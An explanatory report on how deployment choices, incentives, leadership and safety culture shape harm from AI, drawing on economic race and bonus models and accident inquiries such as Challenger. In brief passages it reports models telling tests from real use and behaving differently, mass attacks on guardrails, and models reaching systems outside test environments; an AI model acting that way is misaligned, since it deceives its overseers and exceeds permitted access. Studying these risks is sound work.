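# AI safety beyond design: deployment, incentives and organisational culture

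## What the argument says and the terms it uses

AI safety is the study and practice of preventing harm from artificial intelligence systems. The harm may come from a system's errors, from people misusing it, or from the system acting against its operators' intentions. Much of this work, known as safety by design, takes place before release, when developers choose the training data, train the model to refuse dangerous requests, build filters around it and test the result. Deployment covers putting the model into use, inside or outside the company, and all later decisions about it, including those on access, monitoring, updates and withdrawal.

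Some researchers argue that safety by design is necessary but not enough. They say that whether an AI system harms people also depends on how a company deploys it, what its leaders commit to, what engineers and product designers gain or lose by being careful, and how well staff across the company understand the risks. Few people would dispute that organisations matter. The argument also claims that changing incentives, leadership and training reduces harm, which is harder to establish because these changes might only produce more documents and better-looking reports.

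### Who makes the argument

The idea is older than modern AI. After the Chernobyl accident of 1986, an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) introduced the term "safety culture". The group explained the term in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), which already contains most of today's argument about AI. It wanted a public policy that puts safety above production schedules when the two conflict, clear lines of authority, training that explains the consequences of mistakes as well as the procedures, and rewards that do not depend on output alone. It also expected industry to reply, "But this is what we do already".

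Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024), in *Affirmative safety*, applied this idea to AI by proposing that developers of high-risk systems be required to show regulators that they keep risks below set limits. Developers would submit evidence about their information security, safety culture and emergency response along with technical evidence about the model. Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, gave a reason to include culture. People several levels below senior management create and notice much of the risk, and the managers in between have an incentive to pass on good news, so leaders may hear only a small part of what they need to know. Both papers are proposals modelled on other industries, and neither tests whether AI companies that work this way cause less harm.

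The statement with the broadest backing is a short passage in the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which was written with guidance from more than 100 experts, including nominees of over 30 countries. Under the heading "Leadership commitment and incentives shape risk management practices", Bengio, Clare and colleagues write that culture, leadership structure and incentives affect risk management "in various ways", and that leadership commitment and incentives are "often relevant" to how policies work in practice. For the effect of incentives they cite one source, *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, an interview study by Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020). The rest of the passage describes internal review panels, ethics boards and the case for outside audits. The heading makes a stronger claim than the text below it, which doesn't give the size or direction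 of the effect and concerns risk management, not harm. The same chapter lists the extent to which companies keep their voluntary commitments as an open question.

Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) go further in the *Singapore Consensus*, a statement of research priorities that more than 100 contributors from 13 countries drew up around a meeting in May 2026. Its summary states that many recent AI incidents "have been preventable with existing methods", and that better methods will not suffice without stronger incentives and accountability. The body makes a weaker claim, that "some" incidents were "likely" preventable with established techniques such as red-teaming (having testers attack the system to find its weaknesses) and monitoring.

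Most closed models from reputable developers refuse to produce sexual deepfakes, for example, but some commercial providers lacked effective safeguards. Since other companies block this harm by a known method, those providers' failure to do so was hardly due to a lack of scientific knowledge. Other harms have no reliable technical fix. Participants in a 2025 competition carried out over 60,000 successful attacks on the guardrails of 19 AI systems already in production, and no developer has a method that reliably stops such attacks. Organisational reform could therefore prevent some share of incidents, but the size of that share is so far a matter of expert judgement.

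### What design settles and what it leaves open

By release, the design work has determined what the model learned, which requests it refuses by default, what its filters catch and how it scored in tests. The scores are weaker evidence than they look. Bengio and colleagues note in the safety report that models have become more likely to tell a test from real use and to behave differently in each, and that failing to find a risk does not show that the risk is low. People in the company still have a series of decisions to make, and a bad one can waste good design work.

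A developer can open a model to everyone, admit only customers whose identity it has checked, or start with a small group and expand access. It can also publish the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, for anyone to download. A company that runs the model on its own servers can close the account of a person who misuses it. Once the weights are public, nobody can cut off a user that way, and users can strip out many of the safeguards.

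Safeguards during internal use are a separate matter, because employees may work with a model before any customer sees it. The Singapore Consensus, by Bengio and colleagues, reports that developers now use AI systems to automate major parts of their own safety and oversight work. Someone must decide whether the filters, logs and permission limits that protect the public also apply to the version engineers use. These safeguards slow engineers down, and the people who would be slowed down often make that decision.

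Someone has to monitor an AI system after its release. Campos and colleagues want developers to keep tracking signs of risk in usage records, partly because pre-release estimates may have been too optimistic. Signs may also appear outside the company. The Singapore Consensus cites an analysis of a public forum for ChatGPT users, where discussion of emotional dependence on the chatbot rose sharply nearly six months before the mainstream press reported the problem. Someone assigned to read that forum could have raised the problem earlier.

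Financial pressure is strongest on the decision about who may delay a launch. Campos and colleagues recommend fixed rules for go/no-go decisions and a senior risk officer who challenges the managers making them but is not one of them. Otherwise, they argue, deadlines and performance targets are likely to prevail. They also suggest doing most of the risk work before the final training run starts, long before the release date. The incentive to launch would remain, but that work would be finished before it could interfere.

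Wasil and colleagues recommend that companies plan how to safely cut off access to a model if it proves dangerous. Such a plan needs a named person who can act on it at any hour and will not be penalised if the alarm turns out to be false.

Finally, somebody answers complaints. A user who reports that a chatbot encouraged self-harm may reach a person who can change the product, or a help desk that can only apologise. Similarly, Bengio and colleagues write in the Singapore Consensus that when a company finds a problem itself, staff may escalate it quickly or play it down to get on with other priorities.

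Staged release, monitoring and an off switch are design too, up to a point, since a team can plan them before launch. Campos and colleagues place most of the work in the planning phase for this reason. But a planned off switch still needs a person who will use it when doing so costs revenue, and the argument is about that person's position in the company.

### The terms

The IAEA group defined safety culture as the "assembly of characteristics and attitudes in organizations and individuals" through which nuclear plant safety issues, "as an overriding priority", get the attention their significance warrants. The agency later widened the wording from nuclear plants to "protection and safety issues"; ICRPaedia's *Safety culture* (2019), a radiation-protection glossary, traces the wider version to a 2016 IAEA standard. Safety culture is the shared norms and habits that decide how much weight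 safety gets when it competes with other goals. A software company has a strong safety culture if an engineer who finds a data leak the day before a release expects to be thanked for stopping the release.

The IAEA wording describes only a good culture, which makes it easy to argue in a circle. If a plant's safety record is used to measure its culture, the culture cannot explain the record. The 1991 group lists safety performance among the signs of an effective culture, but it also lists signs that an observer can check separately, such as whether staff follow procedures when a quicker way exists.

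The usual measure of safety culture is safety climate, which is what staff say in surveys about how much their organisation and managers value safety. For example, a software company might ask developers whether their manager would support them if they delayed a release over a security flaw. Such answers reveal little about the deeper parts of a culture. An IAEA leaflet on safety culture distinguishes visible behaviour from the basic assumptions that people in an organisation share, which an observer can only infer.

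An incentive is anything that rewards or penalises an action, such as a bonus, a promotion, company shares, a fine, bad publicity or the fear of dismissal. A software company that pays a bonus for every feature shipped on time gives its developers a financial reason to ship features untested. A manager's visible irritation at a delay can also be an incentive.

Under a just culture, managers do not punish people who report errors in good faith. The legal definition comes from a European aviation law, *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014*, which protects front-line staff from punishment for actions and decisions "commensurate with their experience and training", but not for gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts. The EU's railway agency quotes this definition for use on the railways (ERA, 2022). Campos and colleagues use the term more loosely, for a workplace where people can speak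 up without retaliation. Under that looser meaning, an engineer could be free to report a colleague's mistake and still lose her job for her own. In a software company with a just culture, a developer who accidentally deletes a customer database and says so within the hour keeps her job and helps to find out how it could happen.

Decoupling is commonly understood as a gap between an organisation's stated policy and its daily practice. A software company has decoupled in this sense if its handbook requires a second engineer to review every change but reviewers approve changes without opening them. In *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, Bromley and Powell (2012) argued that this understanding misses another gap, between means and ends. Staff may follow a policy faithfully and still not achieve its purpose, because the policy was the wrong way to achieve it.

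### From commitment to outcome

If changing an organisation is to make AI safer, the change has to pass through a chain of four links:

1. Stated commitment: what leaders promise, in a speech, an internal policy or a published safety framework (a document that says which dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them).
2. Incentives and authority: who gains or loses by acting on the promise, and who has the power to act on it.
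3. Safety practice: what people do to reduce risk, such as an audit, a red-team test or a delayed launch.
4. Safety outcome: the harm that happens or does not.

A commitment can fail at any step between making it and reducing harm. Even on the generous assumption that half of all commitments change incentives, half of those changes alter practice, and half of the altered practices reduce harm, only one commitment in eight reduces harm. Good evidence about a single step is therefore weak evidence about whether commitments reduce harm.

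Most studies test only one link. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored what twelve companies promise. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025) relates leadership and incentives to whether product managers adopt responsible practices, but does not examine what follows from adoption. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of research inside companies, covers practices and the difficulties practitioners face. Research on corporate responsibility outside AI has had the same bias, and *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling* (2024) calls for researchers to move from studying whether companies act to studying how their actions affect society and the environment.

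The reasons are largely practical. Anyone can read a published policy, and staff can describe their own practices in an interview. Harm is harder to count because it may be rare, appear late, or affect people who never learn that an AI system was involved.

An invented example shows how a safety policy can be weakened between the executive who sets it and the staff who carry it out. A company that sells accounting software adds an AI assistant to answer customers' tax questions. The chief executive publishes a policy that no AI product goes out without thorough testing. The head of testing takes this to mean 3,000 trial conversations, about three weeks' work. But the product manager earns a bonus if the assistant launches before the tax-filing season. Only her superior can postpone the launch, and his bonus depends on the same date.

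Development overruns, and the testers get two days. They run 300 conversations, find no seriously wrong answer and record a pass. Nobody has lied, and the policy didn't specify how many conversations to run. But *n* trials without an error show, with 95% confidence, only that the error rate is below roughly 3/*n*, which is 1% for 300 conversations and 0.1% for 3,000. If the true rate is 0.5%, a test of 300 conversations will find no errors more than one time in five, while a test of 3,000 will do so less than once in a million.

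In the first month, customers hold 50,000 conversations with the assistant, and about 250 of them contain seriously wrong advice. Some customers pay penalties. Their complaints go to a help desk whose staff earn credit for closing cases fast and who blame the complaints on user error.

Three researchers could each study one link and report on it correctly without finding the customers who paid penalties. One reads the policy and finds a firm commitment, and another checks the records and finds a passed test. The third surveys the staff, who have heard of no trouble and agree that the company takes safety seriously.

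Suppose the company then ties half the product manager's bonus to having few serious errors on record after three months. She could give the testers their three weeks next time, narrow the definition of "serious", or leave the help desk as it is. All three can help keep the number of recorded errors low, but only the extra testing reduces harm to customers. To tell these responses apart, a researcher would need a measure of harm that the manager does not control, such as the tax authority's record of penalties.

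## Why incentives can undo a safe design: the theory

In the example of the tax assistant, nobody broke a rule and the assistant passed its test, yet customers paid penalties. Theories from engineering and economics explain how this can happen. Systems safety, a branch of engineering, shows how people can be harmed even when every part of a system works as specified. The economics of incentive pay shows why an employee who cares about safety may neglect it when her bonus changes, and models of technological races show why a careful company may do the same when its rivals speed up. These theories describe mechanisms but give little indication of how often they operate inside AI companies.

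### Accidents in which no part fails

Engineers have traditionally explained an accident as a chain of failures. A valve sticks, an alarm stays silent, an operator makes a mistake, and something explodes. On this view, preventing accidents means making each part more reliable and putting barriers between one failure and the next. In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson argued instead that safety is a property of the whole system, including the people who manage it, and that an accident can come from interactions between parts that all work as intended.

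One of her examples, in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), is the explosion at Shell's Moerdijk chemical plant in the Netherlands in 2014. Operators were restarting a reactor after maintenance and warmed it with ethylbenzene, a liquid that everyone at the plant believed could not react with the catalyst inside. Tests had once shown this, but the catalyst's composition had since changed and nobody had repeated the tests. The two did react, gas formed and the pressure rose. An automatic system then closed the outlet to the flare, as designed, to keep liquid out of it, and this trapped the gas. The operators could not see how fast the temperature was rising, thought the reactor was starting too slowly, and added heat. The reactor burst, although no safety device had failed.

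Leveson's model, STAMP, explains accidents in terms of control loops instead of a chain of failures. A controller, which may be a person or a program, acts on a process, gets feedback about it and keeps track of its current state. Accidents happen when the controller is wrong about that state, gets feedback late or not at all, or lacks the means to act. Managers are controllers too, each with a responsibility (what she must keep safe), authority (the actions open to her) and accountability (the feedback by which others judge what she did). The regulator controls the company through a further loop.

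These upper loops were also weak at Moerdijk. The operators had written their own start-up instructions, which no safety expert reviewed. Similar reactions had occurred at other Shell sites, where special conditions prevented an explosion, but the plant's analysts still thought the reaction impossible. Dutch inspectors mostly confirmed that the company had the right documents and made a few spot checks on whether anyone followed them.

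The tax assistant fits the same pattern. The head of testing was responsible for thorough tests but had no authority to move the launch. The chief executive based their view of the product on a test result recorded as a pass and many closed complaints. A better model would have made fewer errors, but the feedback would have been just as misleading.

Incentives affect all of these loops, because they influence which actions managers take and what news employees pass upwards. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) count incentives among the hazards of AI development, meaning conditions that can lead to harm. One result is that staff carry out risk management for its own sake, whether or not it still reduces risk. They also describe a health-care model that did harm although no part of it was broken. It selected patients for extra care by using their medical costs as a sign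 of how ill they were. The developers were worried about bias, but they did not see that Black patients in the United States spend far less on care for equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs.

Misuse raises a similar problem. A phishing email can look like ordinary business correspondence, because the malicious part is the web page it links to, which the model never sees. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) point out in *AI safety is not a model property* that a developer could stop a model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing emails. They make an exception for content that is harmful whatever anyone does with it, such as sexual images of children. In *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, O'Keefe (2024) replies that some safety measures belong in the model, and that blanket statements do not help decide which. The argument about organisations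 rests only on the weaker claim that some harm depends on decisions outside the model.

There is little evidence that the systems approach prevents accidents better than older methods. Leveson writes that very few scientific studies compare STPA, the hazard analysis based on her model, with HAZOP, the usual method in the chemical industry. The one she rates highest concerns a fertiliser plant. Before the plant opened, an expert HAZOP team recommended 436 actions but missed a design flaw that later contributed to a hydrogen fire. An STPA team then analysed the same design information without knowing about the fire. Both methods found the physical failures, and the researchers reported gaps in what the HAZOP team had considered. The study covered a single plant and compared how the methods found hazards on paper.

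The evidence for AI is weaker still. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) applied the method to a very simple type of system and did not compare it with alternatives. It also notes that if a very advanced AI cannot be controlled even in principle, no control structure will work, however well the company is run.

A company could accept the theory and respond by declaring safety its first priority. In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) doubt that this helps much. Researchers who had studied aircraft carriers and US air traffic control credited their safety records partly to agreement on goals. Dulac and colleagues reply that such agreement is easy on a carrier in peacetime, when the purpose is to launch and land aircraft safely and the crew can cancel flights in bad weather with little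 loss. Most organisations exist for some purpose other than safety. NASA's managers said that safety came first, yet before the loss of the space shuttle Columbia they gave shuttle staff a screensaver that counted down to a space-station launch.

### How a shipping bonus crowds out safety

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) tried to explain why so many employees earn fixed wages when economic theory favoured pay by results. They argued that most jobs contain several tasks, some easier to measure than others, and that pay by results draws attention to the tasks the employer measures. In their example, teachers paid according to their pupils' test scores may work harder on basic skills and spend less time on curiosity and clear writing, which the tests do not cover.

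A small version of the model shows how this works for an engineer. Let *a* be the effort she puts into shipping a product and *b* the effort she puts into making it safe. The company pays her a bonus of α per unit of shipping. It pays nothing for safety, but she cares about it, and *m* is what a unit of safety effort is worth to her. Effort is tiring, and γ measures how much work on one task adds to the strain of the other. She chooses *a* and *b* to maximise

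αa + mb − [(a² + b²)/2 + γab]

She adds effort to each task until one more unit would cost her as much as it brings in. For shipping this happens when α = a + γb, and for safety when m = b + γa. Solving the two equations together gives

a = (α − γm)/(1 − γ²)

b = (m − γα)/(1 − γ²)

The formula for safety effort contains the shipping bonus with a minus sign, so a higher bonus means less safety work whenever γ is positive. With γ = 0.5 and m = 0.6, the results are:

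| Shipping bonus (α) | Safety bonus | Effort on shipping (a) | Effort on safety (b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | none | 0.13 | 0.53 |
| 1.0 | none | 0.93 | 0.13 |
| 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.73 | 0.53 |

Raising the shipping bonus from 0.4 to 1 cuts her safety effort by three quarters. At a bonus of 1.2 she would do no safety work. Her values have not changed (*m* is 0.6 throughout), so a survey asking how much she cares about safety would get the same answer before and after. With the shipping bonus at 1, adding a safety bonus of 0.3 brings her safety effort back to 0.53, and she still ships far more than at the start. To keep safety effort constant, the reward for safety has to rise by γ times the rise in the shipping bonus, here 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3.

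The numbers are invented, and the result depends on γ. If γ were zero, the engineer's safety effort would equal *m* whatever the company paid for shipping. If γ were negative, a shipping bonus would increase safety work. A negative γ is plausible for tasks such as automated testing, which helps an engineer release faster and catch faults, but hardly plausible for three weeks of red-teaming before a launch. People who disagree about whether safety and speed conflict may therefore both be right about different tasks.

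The model also treats *m* as fixed. Good staff training might raise it, and a large shipping bonus might lower it by teaching people that only launches count. In the formula, raising *m* by 0.3 has the same effect on behaviour as a safety bonus of 0.3. Culture and safety bonuses are therefore substitutes, and a company that raises the shipping bonus needs a stronger safety culture or a larger safety bonus to keep behaviour the same.

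### When the bonus rewards a clean record

The safety bonus in the table works only if the company can measure safety effort, and usually it can't. A manager is more likely to pay a bonus for a low number of reported incidents. The engineer can then earn it either by preventing incidents or by not reporting them, which is the same choice the tax assistant's product manager faces.

Suppose that each unit of safety effort prevents one incident, that the company pays her 0.3 for every incident fewer on the record, and that the trouble and risk of hiding *h* incidents are equivalent to losing ch²/2 in pay. She will then hide 0.3/c incidents. Prevention still rises by 0.4, from 0.13 to 0.53. But if hiding is easy, with c = 0.25, she also hides 1.2 incidents, so the record improves by 1.6, of which only a quarter is real. Doubling the bonus doubles both the prevention and the hiding, so the real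 share remains a quarter. If hiding is difficult, with c = 4, more than four fifths of the improvement is real.

Hiding incidents can increase harm as well as make the safety record look better than it is, because nobody fixes the cause of an incident that nobody reports. In the case where hiding is easy, the company's payment leads to some prevention but more hiding. Total harm rises if every three hidden incidents lead to more than one new incident, even though the engineer is also working harder on safety. Researchers have measured this kind of under-reporting in other industries.

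Holmstrom and Milgrom note in a footnote that an employer whose workers can manipulate the measure used to set their bonus should weigh the waste this causes against the real work the bonus brings. Alternatively, an outside record like the tax authority's can make it harder to hide information, and a just culture can make it safer to report it.

A whole company can face the same temptation. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that developers have good reason to look for dangerous answers they can train away, because fixing them avoids bad press. Developers have much less reason to look for criminal uses that no training would prevent, because they would then have to admit releasing the model despite knowing about them. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want outsiders to lead this kind of red-teaming, though they add that outside groups have interests too.

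### Why the best bonus may be a weak one

When a company cannot measure safety at all, it can use pay to get more of it only by reducing the reward for the competing task. Suppose a unit of shipping is worth 1 to the company and a unit of safety is worth 1.2. If the company considered only shipping, it would pay the engineer the full 1. To account for the safety work the bonus drives out, it should subtract γ times the value of safety, which gives 1 − 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.4, the bonus in the first row of the table. Holmstrom and Milgrom derive the general version, in which the best bonus is lower still if the worker dislikes risk and the measure of output is unreliable.

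In some cases the best bonus is zero. Holmstrom and Milgrom give the example of a building contractor working on someone's home. The owner can check whether the job ends on time but not how much care the contractor takes, and careless work makes the whole job worthless to her. If the contractor finds all hours equally tiring, any bonus for punctuality will draw every extra hour away from care. A fixed price is therefore best, even though it doesn't reward punctuality. The result assumes that people do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus, which Holmstrom and Milgrom think is true up to a point.

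The IAEA's advisory group wanted rewards that do not depend on output alone, and the model gives a reason for this. It also implies that adding a safety bonus to every other bonus may be the wrong remedy, because if the safety measure is poor, the company does better by weakening the shipping bonus and accepting slower launches.

Besides adjusting pay, a company can change how it divides work. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest giving the tasks that are easy to measure to one worker and the others to a colleague, and paying strong bonuses only to the first. An AI company could pay red-teamers a plain salary and keep launch bonuses for developers. But somebody still has to decide when the testers have had long enough, and a launch bonus would give that person a reason to cut testing short. A rule that no model is released without the chief tester's signature can partly replace a safety bonus, and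 enforcing it doesn't require measuring safety effort.

Holmstrom and Milgrom cite evidence on how firms pay people. Managers of chain-owned fast-food restaurants typically got no bonus on sales or profit, while franchisees, who own their restaurants, kept at least 90% of sales after royalties. This fits the model, because an owner also bears the loss if she neglects the restaurant and a salaried manager does not. The evidence shows that employers behave as if the problem were real, but not how many accidents a badly chosen bonus causes.

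### Races between companies

So far the company has been free to choose its incentives, but competition may put it at a disadvantage if it chooses caution. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI and Society* in 2016) presents a simple model of this situation.

"Racing to the Precipice" models *n* teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins and its AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 1, losing to a rival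 is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows its own or anyone else's capability. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth *se* more to it than seeing a rival win. Against this, if it does win, which happens one time in *n*, a disaster is more likely by ε. The gain and the loss balance when se/μ = 1/n, so

s = μ/(en)

or complete safety if this comes to more than 1. At that point no team gains by changing its choice alone. With μ = 1 and e = 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5. Five teams choose 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster. If enmity halves, the five teams choose 0.4.

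This leads to a serious objection to the idea of safety culture. Suppose one of the five teams has a culture strong enough to insist on complete safety, while the others stay at a safety level of 0.2. It will win only if its capability exceeds that of every rival by more than 0.8, which happens about once in 16,000 races. Its culture may therefore have almost no effect on the chance of disaster, even if it is sincere.

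That result assumes an extreme case in which the race has one winner and the teams choose only once. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, uses a richer model, in which labs divide their computing power between research, safety and customers. In this model, three competing labs pass through the most dangerous period of AI development in 18 months, with a 75% probability of catastrophe. A common rule that sets the same research share for every lab would lengthen the period to 69 months and cut the probability to about 4%. If only one lab adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down only part of the way, and most of the benefit is lost. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan calls them illustrative, so the gap between a common rule and one lab's restraint matters more here than the percentages.

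Company leaders have described their position in similar terms. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, quote Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who both said in January 2026 that they would favour a pause if every competitor paused too. Amodei added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 participants play such a race in pairs. In each round a player chose safe development, which moved her forward 1 step, or unsafe development, which moved her 1.5 steps and paid more at once but raised her risk of a setback if she won or tied. The researchers had predicted that a higher maximum risk would make people more careful and that their general attitude to risk would matter. Neither prediction held, and players facing a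 maximum risk of 90% chose unsafe development as often as those facing 60%. Players were more likely to choose unsafe development if their rival had done so in the previous round and, less consistently, if they were falling behind. These patterns came from exploratory analysis after the planned tests had failed, and the participants were not running AI companies, so the experiment gives only modest support to the race model.

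### Changing the payoffs from outside

The reply to the objection is that the payoffs in a race are not laws of nature. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a team that causes a disaster fares no worse than one that watches a rival cause it. Suppose instead that the team responsible has to pay a penalty *L*, with μ = 1 and e = 1 as before. Cutting safety by ε now costs (1 + L)ε/n, while winning is worth only s − (1 − s)L. Setting the two sides equal gives

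s = 1/n + L/(1 + L)

With five teams and a penalty as large as the prize, safety rises from 0.2 to 0.7 and the chance of disaster falls from 80% to 30%. A penalty four times the prize brings complete safety. Teams don't have to become more virtuous or trust their rivals, because each expects the others to face the same penalty. A company can also maintain its internal culture more easily, because caution puts it at less of a disadvantage against competitors.

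This works only if somebody can collect the penalty. A disaster bad enough to destroy the company or the courts makes *L* zero again. For smaller harms the prospects are mixed. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) finds little evidence that the major AI developers are too poor to pay damages, the traditional worry about liability. But under current law courts are unlikely to hold developers liable for various harms that arise from many AI systems interacting, because it would be hard to prove which system caused them.

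Regulators can inspect companies before any harm occurs, and fining a company for skipping tests changes its incentives even where the eventual disaster would leave nobody to sue. But inspectors may look mainly at documents, as they did at Moerdijk. A trial of workplace inspections outside AI tested whether they reduce injuries or only improve the paperwork.

Bad publicity can act as a fine too. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) describes a market in which competing firms build products on one provider's AI model and suffer lost reputation or regulatory penalties when it misbehaves. Competition generally makes these firms invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profits, the opposite of the result in the race models. The provider, however, may invest too little, because it is not fully paid for the benefit its safety work brings to others. A legal minimum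 raises safety investment, but a strict one cuts profits and might drive the provider out of the market.

The two results differ partly because they concern different kinds of harm. Tsoy's model covers everyday errors, such as toxic language or unqualified advice, which customers notice and which soon cost the firm money. In the race models the harm is rare and catastrophic, and it falls on everyone. Publicity can probably discipline a company over a rude chatbot, but it is less likely to work for a danger that nobody has seen yet.

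On 29 September 2026 the heads of six companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which tests how far voluntary inspection can go. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it calls for internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent outside auditor and a board committee that receives the reports. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord creates no new legal requirements.

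As written, the accord follows the systems theory closely, with feedback running up to the board. But it contains no penalty, and Gan argues that it will not slow the race because each lab still gains as much from going faster. The audits could still reduce risk by improving safety work. In Gan's model, even requiring every lab to use a quarter of its computing power for safety would lower the probability of catastrophe only from 75% to about 54%.

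Audits might also let rivals confirm that a competitor has slowed down. In the model by Fudenberg and Koh, two firms that can each see immediately when the other stops will both stop at some definite point. If they find out too late, racing until disaster can become self-sustaining, because a firm that stops cannot expect its rival to respond in time. But Armstrong and colleagues found that teams take more risks when they know how capable they are. With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, the chance of disaster rises from one half to two thirds. An inspector who reports whether a lab has paused is therefore more useful than one who publishes how far ahead it is.

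### Whether AI companies can build a safety culture

Outside pressure can make safety in a company's interest, but its staff still have to do the work. David Manheim, who studies AI risk, argued in 2023 that safety culture is essential for AI and unusually hard to create in that field. Without people who care, he wrote, most safety measures become box-ticking, as happened when fraudulent companies passed their audits and car makers cheated on emissions tests.

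Manheim gave several reasons why a safety culture is hard to build in AI. A safety culture usually depends on agreement about the risks, and AI researchers disagree about them. People stay careful when they are regularly exposed to a danger or suffer from its effects, but most AI risks are rare, lie in the future or fall on others. Safety cultures in other fields grew around routines such as checklists and drills, which suit known hazards better than new ones. AI researchers and developers also took their habits from universities, where few researchers think about the risks of their own work, and from start-ups, which like to move fast. Companies were also not hiring people who care about safety culture. Manheim proposed systematic searches for future risks, red-teaming and audits as partial remedies, though he thought audits were most useful once a company already prioritises safety.

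One reader replied that history was even more discouraging, because industries adopt safety habits only after people have died. The two worst reactor accidents, at Chernobyl and Fukushima, came after the reforms that followed the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in the United States, and the reader suspected that minimum criteria had replaced real concern. Manheim welcomed the comment and pointed to a history of how nuclear safety culture rose and then declined. But those reforms were largely American, and the later accidents happened in the Soviet Union and Japan, which weakens the example.

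Manheim's claim about exposure is also open to doubt, because exposure to danger without an accident seems to make people relax as readily as it makes them careful. In another online discussion, a participant described a high-containment laboratory where staff worked in protective suits with the virus that causes COVID-19. Despite a month of training and an exam, they put off changing filters and batteries when the suits signalled that they were due. This account is second-hand and concerns one laboratory, but it fits a pattern that accident investigators know well and call normalisation of deviance.

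AI companies also have more incidents to learn from now than when Manheim wrote. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have all disclosed cases in which their models reached systems outside the test environment. Staff who have watched this happen no longer need to imagine it, although the intrusions affected the systems' owners, not the engineers.

Manheim contrasted AI companies with airlines, nuclear operators and hospitals, where everyone understands that work stops if there is a safety problem. An airline earns nothing while its aircraft are grounded, so its managers have a financial reason to care about safety, and regulators created much of that reason. If safety culture in those industries rests partly on the power to stop work, AI companies may lack it because nobody yet has the power to stop them, which is a more hopeful conclusion because that could change.

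## What accident investigations found

The idea that safety depends on management as well as machinery comes largely from inquiries into disasters. Investigators usually found the part that had failed, then discovered that people in the organisation had known about the danger, sometimes for years, and that pay, customers or the chain of command had kept them from acting. Three American cases show how this happened. In all three, investigators had access to internal documents, so the evidence does not rest only on people's memories.

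### Challenger: eight years of warnings

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Its booster rockets were built in segments, with two rubber O-rings sealing each joint. A joint on the right-hand booster leaked, and hot gas burned through the wall. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that NASA and Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had evidence of the joint's weakness as early as 1977.

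A test in 1977 showed that ignition pressure, which was supposed to tighten the joint, opened it. Engineers at the Marshall Space Flight Center, the part of NASA that managed the boosters, objected in writing in 1978 and 1979, and the commission found no reply. The design assumed that hot gas would never touch the O-rings, but it burned one on the shuttle's second flight, in 1981. In December 1982 Marshall accepted that the second ring might not work as a backup once the joint had opened. Shuttle rules required a backup, but NASA waived the rule in March 1983, less than a week before the next flight.

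The warnings grew stronger in 1985. In January a shuttle flew with its O-rings at 53°F (12°C), the coldest so far, and soot got past the first ring in four joints. After an April flight, engineers found a ring that had never sealed and had lost 0.171 inches of rubber. Their calculations had put the maximum loss at 0.090 inches. In response, Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project at Marshall, imposed a "launch constraint", a formal flag on a safety problem, and then waived it for six flights in a row.

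At Thiokol, the engineer Roger Boisjoly warned a vice-president in July that the company could lose a shuttle and its launch pad. In October his colleague Bob Ebeling began a report with the word "HELP!" because other departments were delaying the team assigned to fix the joint. In December Thiokol asked NASA to close the O-ring problem in NASA's tracking system, although nobody had solved it. When the commission asked why, a Thiokol manager answered, "Because I was asked to do it." NASA's records listed the problem as closed five days before the launch, which Mulloy later called an error.

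On the evening of 27 January the forecast for launch time was 26°F. Thiokol's engineers advised against launching below 53°F, and the company's managers passed this advice to Marshall in a conference call. One Marshall official said he was appalled. Mulloy objected that under such a limit NASA might not be able to launch until April. Thiokol's managers then left the call to confer. The most senior of them told Bob Lund, the vice-president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made the final decision to recommend a launch.

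Lund later told the Presidential Commission that Thiokol normally had to show that its boosters were ready to fly. That evening, he felt it had to prove they would fail, which nobody could do. The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had overruled their engineers to accommodate a major customer.

Mulloy's superior at Marshall also decided not to report the dispute to the next level of NASA, and Marshall's director heard at five in the morning that it had been resolved. The launch director testified that he would not have launched if he had known about the 53°F limit.

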